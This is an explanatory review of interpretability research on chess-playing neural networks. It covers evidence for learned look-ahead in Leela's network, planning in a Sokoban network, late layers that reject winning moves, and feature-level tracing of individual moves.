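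Scoring two lines and choosing the better one would still be a very small search. Cruz's results do not show the network finding a problem in one line and then turning to another, the way an engine's search does.

Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that avoids the arithmetic problem by measuring the value output. The team set up positions with two different first moves that both lead to checkmate. The network still predicted a win when they disrupted one of the moves, but when they disrupted both, the prediction fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as one would expect if the network needs only one working mate to predict a win. This is a better test of comparison than the policy result, but the team tried it on only a few positions and found no easy way to collect more.

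### The case for patterns

The most developed objection is *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), in which the LessWrong user p.b. argues that the network has learned "multi-move patterns". On this view, it recognises that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns the exceptions. The move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

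Such a pattern has to include h4, because the rook will need that square. Patching h4 would therefore do just as much damage to a network that recognises the pattern as to one that follows the moves. A probe could also recover the rook's destination from either network. p.b. argues that these methods cannot distinguish the two explanations even in principle, since both networks need the same information and differ only in how they obtain it.

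The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions. If the network had never seen a bishop block this mate, it would miss the defence by matching patterns but find it by playing through the moves. To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look unlike normal games and usually have surprising solutions. From 193,704 problems on the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, p.b. kept 1,895 that follow the normal rules and have only one winning move. White wins in all of them, and in 1,274 White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

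The network chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems. p.b. then looked for signs that it had also seen the win:

- Longer mates should be harder for a player who calculates, but the network solved them more often than short ones.
- Its predicted chance of winning should rise sharply when it has found a mate. It averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed.
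- A player who sees a forced mate can ignore the material count. In correctly solved problems, the network's predicted chance of winning still fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material.

p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of the network's success, while conceding that the results also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps.

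The result on length is the weakest of the three. As p.b. notes, composers of short problems have fewer moves, so they probably make the first one more surprising. Mates that take White more than four turns also lie beyond the seventh move, where Cruz found almost no signal, so a network with limited look-ahead would not find them either.

The network's low estimates of its winning chances are harder to dismiss. A mate in two turns is only three moves long, the length that Jenner and colleagues studied, and the network was no more confident there. Jenner and colleagues suggested in reply that many of the correct first moves were lucky guesses, natural-looking moves that the network chose without seeing why they win. Their filter was meant to remove such cases by discarding any puzzle the small network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that it selected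 positions unfairly.

Some evidence also suggests that the two outputs share information in ordinary tactical puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions while measuring the predicted chance of winning, they found that the third move's square and L12H12 mattered for this prediction as well as for the choice of move. The composed problems may show how poorly this sharing carries over to unfamiliar positions, which is also what p.b. set out to test.

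### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that the network contains information about the squares of future moves and that this information affects its choice of move. By the definition used here, that is look-ahead. The two sides disagree about how general the underlying process is.

For p.b., a network looks ahead only if it can follow a line of moves it has never met and see what is there. Jenner instead sees a continuous range between pattern recognition and look-ahead. A network might learn only that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4. It could then extend this to the whole h-file, to any rook mate, and finally to mates by other pieces. The pattern becomes a procedure somewhere in this progression, but there is no clear boundary. Jenner places Leela's network in the middle of the range, mainly because the same attention heads work across many different positions.

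p.b. and the look-ahead team disagree less about search than their titles suggest. In the exchange under p.b.'s post, the team agreed that most of the network's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead may account for only a small part of its strength. They objected to p.b. ruling out a larger part based on one unusual set of problems. Jenner suspects that the network sometimes compares several lines, but the team does not claim this in the published study. Cruz, who ran later experiments, says they cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

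p.b. proposed an experiment that might settle more. A researcher would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. For one tactic, the researcher would remove every example from the mate data but keep the move data. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise the mate, and one that relies on stored patterns should not. Jenner expected the network to pass anyway if the tactic was narrow, because the two outputs share most of their computation. The test would therefore be most informative for a broad family of tactics, such as all mates on the back rank.

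### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a related experiment on a different network. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to copy Stockfish's choices, after removing the 0.43% of the data with positions that can arise only through promotion, such as those with three white queens. The model fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the missing kind, compared with 58.8% of normal puzzles, so its tactical knowledge did not depend on having seen the same set of pieces.

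The model did worse when the whole position was strange. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time. White may have many winning moves in such positions, so the 2% figure probably understates how well it played. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model finished third of six at normal chess but fifth at Fischer random chess, where Stockfish can search just as well as usual.

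On Lichess, the same model had almost equal ratings in the two games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because its opponents there, many of them human, also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Fischer random chess. Their model is far weaker than Leela's network and learned from different data, so the comparison is indirect. Still, its results fit neither a store of fixed patterns, which should have failed on the puzzles with extra queens, nor a general search, which should have lost much less in Fischer random chess.

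Cruz saw a similar weakness in Leela's network. None of the Lichess puzzles had two different first moves that each led to mate in two turns with the 112 pattern, so Cruz made some by hand. Even in fairly simple positions, the network sometimes chose neither mate, though a conventional search three moves deep would always find one.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

Researchers have described planning in much more detail in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the activations that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and affects those actions. The network also moves in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute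 before it pushes a box.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how the network builds the plan. It has separate sets of activations for different directions of movement. If a "right" activation is high at a square, a box there will be pushed right. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one or a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it. Where two paths compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

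The evidence includes interventions on both the plan and the process that builds it. When the researchers erased the memory held in the path activations, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other activations. When they cut the connections through which two competing paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active. They also used their description of the network to extend its abilities. Although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, it solved a 40 by 40 level after they strengthened the path-building connections by a factor of 1.4.

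That last result is close to the kind of generalisation p.b. asks for, and nobody has shown anything like it for look-ahead in Leela. The Sokoban network's task is easier because there is no opponent and the plan can be drawn directly on the board. The network also runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activations from one step to the next, so it can apply one rule for extending a path as many times as it needs to. Leela's network runs each of its 15 different layers only once. If it extends a line of play from the first move to the third and then the fifth, it has to do all of this within those layers, which may be why the signal fades by the seventh move.

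## Why does Leela's network find a winning move and then reject it?

Leela's network shows the same signs of look-ahead in many puzzles it gets wrong as in those it solves. In the failed puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, a middle layer already ranked the winning move first, but a later layer ranked another move above it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (first posted in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and since revised), they propose that the last layers favour safe moves and that this can outweigh the result of the look-ahead.

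### Reading a move from every layer

The network normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens produces them after any layer by passing that layer's activations to the output stage, as if the network ended there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020, and the LessWrong post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies it to Maia-3.

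Leela's network needed an adapted version. In most language models, each stage adds its result to a running total of activations and otherwise leaves the total alone, so a researcher can feed the total after any layer to the output. Leela's network rescales the total after every stage:

new activations = normalise(α × old activations + the stage's result)

Here α is a constant of about 2.34, and normalising brings each square's numbers to a standard scale. The activations after layer 5 have therefore missed rescalings that they would normally go through before the output stage. Sandmann and colleagues send them through the remaining layers with every stage's result set to zero and the constants that normalisation adds left out, so those layers only rescale the activations. Keeping the constants would have changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

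Some other versions of the lens train a small translator between the middle layers and the output. The translator learns to reproduce the network's final answer, so it would tend to hide the middle layers' disagreements with that answer, which are what matter here. The zeroing method doesn't train anything, but its readings still need some care because the network wasn't trained to produce middle-layer activations that the output stage could use directly.

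### Playing strength by layer

This network's layers run from 0 to 14. Sandmann and colleagues turned each layer's reading into a player that always chooses the most probable move, and each pair of players played 400 games.

| Move read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 2 | 730 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
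| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 11 together add only 124 points, while the last three layers add 1,151. The jump begins in the layer that contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. This fits the idea that look-ahead starts to affect the choice of move there, although the timing alone is not enough to establish it. The same players finished in roughly the same order when they played other bots on Lichess.

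Playing strength rises almost steadily through the layers, but the ranking of moves doesn't steadily approach its final order. In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early layers tend to rank the legal moves closer to the reverse of the final order than to the order itself, and the layers' rankings have little in common with the final one until about layer 12.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6 and the rook mate on h4, the network ends up choosing the correct move, but that move becomes less likely at one of the later layers. After layer 0, the top choice is a queen check on g8, with 40%. By layer 4 it is a rook move that attacks Black's queen, with 69%, and this stays on top through layer 8. The knight sacrifice, which is the correct move, first takes the lead at layer 9 with 15%, climbs to 53% at layer 12, falls to 33% at layer 13 and finishes at 71%.

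### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the correct move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, including four with different sizes or training histories.

For a closer study they used the 8,648 forgotten puzzles on which they had repeated the look-ahead experiments.

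Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice somewhere in the winning line. The first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3%, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move, which is none of these. Four of the published examples show how far the probabilities can fall:

| Correct move | Highest earlier probability | Final probability | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 with check | 88.3% (layer 12) | 5.8% | Queen retreats to c8 (37.0%) |
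| Rook takes on g4 with check | 88.0% (layer 10) | 12.1% | Rook checks on f1 (40.4%) |
| Rook takes on g7 with check | 82.7% (layer 10) | 31.6% | King steps to f1 (53.0%) |
| Queen takes on c8 with check | 72.8% (layer 5) | 28.7% | Queen takes on a7 (63.7%) |

In the first example, Black has a forced mate that begins with the capture on f1. After any other move, Stockfish puts Black at least four pawns behind. The capture is the most probable move at every layer from 0 to 13, although its probability drops to 30.6% by layer 13. At the last layer, a queen retreat becomes the most probable move.

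The network's mistake in the third example is similarly serious, but its mistake in the second is milder. In the second example, Stockfish scores the rook check on f1 as almost exactly equal, so the network misses a win but doesn't make a losing move.

The value output seems to contradict the policy in these puzzles. If a researcher plays the moves and runs the network again, the value output is more favorable after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. In the f1 puzzle, it gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

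But this comparison uses positions in which the move has already been played. In the puzzle position itself, the value output does not predict a win either. Across the forgotten puzzles, it gives the solver an average winning chance of 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure with an equation that links the two outputs:

V(s) = Σ π(m) × V(position after m)

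The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that can follow it, weighted by the policy's probability for the move that leads to each. For the forgotten puzzles, this weighted average is a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the network gives directly. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has a policy probability of 16.9%. The policy and value outputs are therefore consistent, and the low value estimate reflects the high probability that the policy gives to other moves.

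### Was the winning move really worked out?

The network may not have found the "forgotten" solutions for good reasons. Its early layers favor captures and checks, and most puzzle solutions begin with one. In the f1 puzzle, the winning queen capture already has 46% probability after layer 0, and the other leading choices are also queen captures. At that depth the network plays at a rating of 609 and has surely not calculated a mate, so the right move ranks first by luck.

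The better evidence comes from cutting the connection in L12H12 between the squares of the third and first moves. Sandmann and colleagues first used patching to check for look-ahead, and found it in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test. They then cut the connection in the 2,068 of these where the correct move still ranked first at layer 13.

| Connections cut | Correct move loses first place at layer 13 |
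|---|---|
| The one from the third move's square to the first's, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest of those others | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 and the matching one in L13H3 | 44.4% |

So the middle of the network often prefers the winning move in these puzzles because of look-ahead. The true share may be higher than 44.4%, since the information can probably travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, the early preference may have come from a general tendency to capture pieces, and the later layers may have dropped a move that had no sound basis in the network's computation.

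### The late shift towards safe play

To find out what changes in the last layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured which of Stockfish 8's hand-written concepts each layer's moves tend to improve. For a concept c and a layer ℓ, they computed this concept preference:

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

The sum runs over all legal moves, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the logit lens gives to move m at that layer. Suppose the only legal moves are a quiet move that improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and a sacrifice that worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them 30% and 70% has a preference of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 40 = −22. If a later layer gives them 80% and 20%, its preference is +8. The preference measures whether a layer gives more probability to moves that improve king safety, whereas a probe measures whether king safety can be read from the layer's activations.

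Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers on average favour attacking moves, which create threats or expose the enemy king. From layer 11 onwards, this preference declines, and the preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grows.

The measure covers only one move ahead, so it counts a sacrifice that leads to checkmate two turns later as a loss of safety. Part of the shift may therefore reflect how Stockfish 8's terms score a position in the middle of a combination. The shift also coincides with the largest gain in playing strength, so the late layers' shift toward safer moves usually helps in ordinary positions.

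### Steering against the preference for safety

If caution is what displaces the winning moves, weakening it should bring them back. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the full network's preference for that concept fastest. They averaged these directions over 10,000 ordinary game positions, without using any puzzles, and then applied this change:

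h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × v

Here h is a square's list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The same change applies to all 64 squares. A negative α lowers the preference. An α of −0.5 is a large change, because the vector it adds is half as long as h.

They tried twelve strengths at every layer on the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues had compiled. To avoid choosing a setting that happened to suit those puzzles, they picked the strength on a random half, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which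 they had not used to choose it.

Fifty random directions, tested in the same way, had a much smaller effect. The other safety concepts also had effects in the expected direction. However, reducing the network's emphasis on the safety of the player's own king helped only in the last layers and raised the rate to at most 90.9%.

### Less caution, or just more aggression?

The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In these puzzles, steering cannot have recovered a solution that an earlier layer had found, at least not one that the logit lens could detect. The published percentages imply that they account for roughly 240 of the 519 gains. Perhaps steering makes the network play more aggressively, which would help in puzzles because people select them for their surprising and forceful solutions.

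The forgotten puzzles in the same set recovered more often, at 62.4%. This is consistent with steering removing a specific obstacle, but the correct move was also closer to being the network's first choice before steering. In the larger collection of forgotten puzzles, the final layer still gives the correct move a median probability of 16%, so a general push towards forcing moves would often be enough to put it first.

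Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. If steering worked only by promoting certain kinds of move, the concepts that separate them best should steer best. The correlation was moderate, at 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts did clearly better than this correlation predicted, and the opponent's threats stood out most. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.

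Another result points more directly to the final layer. With steering at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king, the network solved 92.1% of all puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appeared in the final layer, which in most cases had stopped lowering that move's probability. The probability barely changed in the middle layers, where it should have risen if steering had helped the network find better moves.

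These results make it likely that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. They do not fully distinguish it from a general tendency to attack, because both would produce many of the same gains. The 129 lost puzzles are only about 1.5% of those the network had solved, but a puzzle set contains few positions where the tempting sacrifice is a mistake. A stricter test would use such positions or have the steered network play whole games, where unsound sacrifices lose points.

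Sandmann and colleagues also do not identify the attention heads or other components that produce the caution, and they ran the steering experiments on only one network. However, other researchers have traced a single missed mate-in-one to an over-cautious feature.

### Is the training target to blame?

If the self-play search undervalued sacrifices, the network would reject them simply because it was trained to imitate that search. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that generated the network's training data.

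On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. But these positions probably never came up in self-play, so the network applied what it had learned from other positions, where caution usually works better.

The policy part of the training loss, where lower is better, shows the same trade-off.

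| Policy read after | Loss on forgotten puzzles | Loss on solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Final layer | 2.223 | 0.523 |

The final layer greatly improves the prediction on puzzles the network solves and worsens it on the forgotten ones. Training that reduces the average loss will allow this trade-off if positions like the forgotten puzzles are rare.

The final layer is responsible for only some of these cases, though. At layer 13, the correct move ranks first in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the others, an earlier layer has already ranked another move above it.

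### How the engine's search repairs the error

In a real game, Leela's search can recover a rejected move because the value output correctly evaluates the position after that move. In the f1 puzzle, the winning capture starts with a probability of only 5.8%. Once the search has tried it, the capture's average result Q is close to +1, compared with about −0.99 for the queen's retreat, so most of the later visits go to the capture.

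Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search this takes by running the engine on the forgotten puzzles, first with its normal policy and then with a policy read from layer 13, while keeping the value output the same.

| Positions searched | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the layer-13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
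| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

At the roughly 40,000 positions a second quoted earlier, Leela searches 2,048 positions in about a twentieth of a second, so the error does little harm at the root of a long search. But the engine evaluates most positions deeper in the tree far fewer times, and there a low probability can still make it miss a winning move. Removing the last layer would not be a good remedy, because the layer-13 policy gets only 76.7% of the solved puzzles right with a single position searched, although the difference nearly disappears after 32 positions.

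Search doesn't correct the error when the value output is also wrong. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the self-play search did not rank the correct move first, mostly because the value output rated the position after that move as lost.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar problem, since other researchers have found that late layers can override correct answers in middle layers, such as when a prompt contains false examples. A model without an external search would have nothing to correct such an override. It is still unknown whether the two cases share a cause.

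## Can the computation behind a single move be traced through the network?

Sandmann and colleagues could identify the layer at which Leela's network drops a winning move, but not which parts of that layer are responsible. Layers and attention heads are too coarse for that because each carries many kinds of information. To trace a move from the board to the policy output, researchers first have to split the activations into pieces small enough to interpret individually.

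### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious units to trace are neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer's feed-forward stage, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more facts than it has neurons by storing each fact as a pattern across several neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record three facts about a position:

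| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A knight is pinned | 1 | 0 |
| A file is open | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A pawn is passed | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three facts, and a reading of −0.5 could mean an open file or a passed pawn. The two numbers together still identify the fact, as long as the facts rarely occur at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises this loss, where ĥ is the rebuilt version:

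‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, a good autoencoder would learn one feature for each row of the table.

In chess, a program can check whether a feature matches the label researchers gave it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* tests features from chess and Othello networks against about 1,000 computable properties of the board, such as whether a knight is on f3 or whether any piece is pinned. One feature responded when an en passant capture was available.

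### An early search for plans

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used sparse autoencoders to look for plans in a convolutional Leela network. Each training example combined the activations for a starting position with those for a later position, from either a good line of play or a worse one. Poupart divided the features into two groups. Training pushed the "common" features to respond equally to both lines, so that they would describe the starting position. It pushed each "differentiating" feature to respond to only one line, so that it would describe what was special about a plan.

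A probe did poorly at telling good lines from bad ones using the differentiating features. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with those features and 0.537 with the common ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the examples came from good lines, so the features captured little of what made a line good. Poupart hand-picked the features to present, including two that seem to concern piece safety and rook threats. The evidence for both interpretations is a few positions where the features are strongly active.

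### Sparse replacements for whole layers

The most complete attempt to trace a move is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Rui Lin, Zhenyu Jin and colleagues. They studied BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network but not how a layer produced them, so Lin and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward stage and learns to predict that stage's output, again with only a few features active at a time. Each feature responds to one pattern and adds another to the activations, so it represents a small step of the computation.

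Feed-forward stages process each square separately, so transcoders cannot explain how a bishop on d3 affects what the network computes at h7. That takes attention. Zhengfu He and colleagues had designed a sparse replacement for attention in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). In place of a layer's few dozen attention heads, it has thousands of tiny ones that each transfer a single number. Lin and colleagues call these features too. The strength of one at square i is:

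z(i) = Σ A(i, j) × v(j)

The sum runs over all squares j. A(i, j) is the share of attention that square i gives to square j, and v(j) is the number the feature reads from square j. Suppose h7 gives 80% of its attention to d3, where the number is 5, and 20% to squares where it is 0.5. The feature's strength at h7 is then 4.1, of which 4.0 came from d3. A researcher can therefore see where the information on a square came from.

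These replacements originally had many dead parameters, which contribute nothing. The experiments in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) greatly reduced the number of dead parameters by starting each group of tiny heads close to one of the original heads. Lin and colleagues did something similar. They trained transcoders and attention replacements for every layer on activations from 800 million squares in Lichess games. Each has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square.

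### What the features respond to

Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored samples of the features and of ordinary neurons on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. The players also found the features more complex than the neurons, so the features did not score higher on consistency just by responding to trivial things. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares the information came from. The gap between features and neurons is large, although there were only three raters.

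Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule for each selected feature and compared it with up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. Precision is the share of activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of rule-fitting squares on which the feature is active.

| Description of the feature | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Destination of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
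| Square that the player's knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Square that an enemy rook covers along its rank | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square of the same colour as the king's square | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the network's top move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Mate threat by the enemy queen | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

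Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall figures mostly to descriptions that are too broad. The same-colour feature, for example, is active on fewer than a tenth of the squares that fit its description, so the description must omit something that determines where the feature is active. The precision figures can also make a description seem more accurate than it is. The rule for the layer-13 feature tests only whether a queen or rook could give check on the square, so the 64.5% precision does not support the stronger claim about mate.

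### Building a pathway for one move

Lin and colleagues call the set of features behind a move, together with the connections between them, a reasoning pathway. They build it by removing features one at a time:

1. Run the network on the position and list the features active on each square.
2. Subtract one feature's contribution from the activations, let the rest of the network run normally, and record the change in the probability of the chosen move.
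3. Repeat this for the other active features and keep the ones with the largest effects (200 in the main example).
4. Remove each of these again and measure how much the strength of every later feature on the list changes. Draw a connection where the change exceeds 10%.

The subtraction in step 2 is a form of steering:

h′ = h + α × a × w

Here a is the feature's strength and w is the direction it adds to the activations. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −2 reverses the contribution's direction while keeping its size the same.

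Researchers who trace language models usually calculate such connections rather than measure them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds the attention patterns fixed, which reduces the rest of the calculation to simple sums. Lin and colleagues let the later layers respond freely, so their measurements include cases where removing a feature changes which squares attend to each other.

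The pathways describe the network only as accurately as the replacements do. In every layer, the replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in the original outputs, and they do worst for attention in the middle layers. These errors do not build up from layer to layer because the interventions run on the original network. But a pathway cannot include any computation the replacements miss.

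### A mate in one with a probability of 28.8%

In the main example, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7. The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. The network gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. This failure is unusual, since the network solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles.

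The pathway for the mate contains three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that bring information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut the attention from h7 to d3 in all three, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they steered against the features with α at −2, the probability fell to 0.7%.

The paper attributes the small first effect to redundancy, since several layers carry similar information and the network can manage without some of it. The three features do add similar patterns to the activations, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.17 for random features. But the fall to 0.7% is weak evidence of how much the network relies on the bishop's support, because at −2 the intervention adds a reversed signal that the network would not normally produce. The fall to 23.4% is a better measure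 of what these three connections contribute in this position.

The rook test is more convincing. A layer 0 feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. It is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7 behind the knight. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

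This is expected in chess, because a rook defending h7 could take the queen. Later features changed accordingly. A layer-8 feature for squares the queen can target disappeared from h7, and the layer-13 feature for checks by the queen or rook weakened by 31.5%. Lin and colleagues do not report copying an unrelated feature to h7 for comparison, so part of the drop could come from any disturbance to that square. Still, the test links a named feature to a specific chess fact, to later features, and to the choice of move.

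### The pawn on g2

Lin and colleagues next asked why the mate's probability was so low. It rose to 91.7% when they removed White's pawn on g2 from the board, although the pawn plays no part in the mate. Removing a single layer 0 feature on g2, which marks the player's own pawns, raised the probability to 90.6%.

The match between the two figures is less surprising than it looks, because for the later layers, a first-layer feature that records a pawn is nearly equivalent to the pawn itself. It is harder to explain why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues propose that the network overvalues its own defences, so that with the pawn on g2, it treats White's queen and king as safe and becomes less sensitive to an immediate win.

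Their evidence for the intermediate steps is much weaker than the headline result:

| Intervention | Effect on the moves |
|---|---|
| Remove the own-pawn feature on g2 | Mate rises by 61.8 percentage points |
| Steer against a queen-exchange feature (α = −2) | Mate rises by 3.6 points, queen capture on d7 by 2.0 |
| Copy a rook-threat feature from g2 to g7 | Pawn capture on g7 falls by 3.2 points |

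Removing the g2 feature weakens the queen-exchange feature by 37%, and the queen-exchange feature's strength correlates with whether the queen is protected (0.52). But steering against the queen-exchange feature makes the queen capture on d7 more likely, while removing the g2 feature cuts the probability of that capture to 0.3%. The queen-exchange feature therefore cannot account for most of the pawn's effect.

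Another possible explanation is that White's two alternatives look more dangerous without the pawn, because the square in front of White's king is then empty. The network scores each move before calculating probabilities. Removing the feature raised the mate's score by 1.5 and lowered the scores of the pawn and queen captures by 3.1 and 4.2. Those drops alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 70%. The pawn may therefore lower the mate's probability largely by making two other captures look playable.

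"Conservative" is also a doubtful word for the network's preference here, since both alternatives are captures and one gives check. In most of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used to show caution in the late layers, the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. This single position does not establish that the preference here has the same cause.

### Four more pathways

Another published pathway is for a sacrifice like the one in the look-ahead experiments, in which a knight moves to g6 and a rook then mates on h4. Before the knight moves, several rook-attack features are active on h4. An attention feature in layer 14 carries information from there to g6, where it can affect the knight move. L12H12, the head that Jenner and colleagues studied in another Leela network, plays a similar role, but this pathway also includes features that indicate what the information is about.

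In a defensive example, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and the network moves a knight to guard the square. One attention feature carries information about the knight to the h7 square, and another carries information from h7 to the knight's destination square. In a third example, a queen check on c4 also prevents a mate threat, and the pathway for this move includes features for both the attack and the defense.

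In the last example, the network gives 42.7% to a quiet-looking knight sacrifice on e5. Lin and colleagues say a player rated above 2100 might miss it. They interpret the pathway as representing several ideas, including opening the d-file for a rook and preparing a queen check on f7. These interpretations sound like a strong player's comments, but they need caution because anyone who knows why the move is good can find a suitable story in 200 features. Lin and colleagues do not describe interventions on these separate ideas like those in the main example.

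### Does the network reason about two moves in parallel?

To compare pathways across many positions, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two sets.

| Positions | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
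| Top move at least 80 points ahead | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | under 1 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network supports parallel reasoning about different moves. The features that influence different moves certainly overlap little, but the network's design would produce some of this separation anyway. The policy reads only a move's starting and destination squares, so nearly all the influential features in the last layers must be on those squares. Two moves between different squares therefore have few of these features in common. Their notation also treats a feature on g7 and the same feature on h7 as separate items. If the overlap is calculated that way, it would be low even if the network applied an identical calculation to both moves.

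A second measurement avoids some of these problems. In positions where the top move is far ahead of the second, removing a feature changes later features in the same move's pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. The two pathways therefore hardly affect each other. But the second move in these positions has a probability below 10%, so they are poor examples of positions with two serious candidates.

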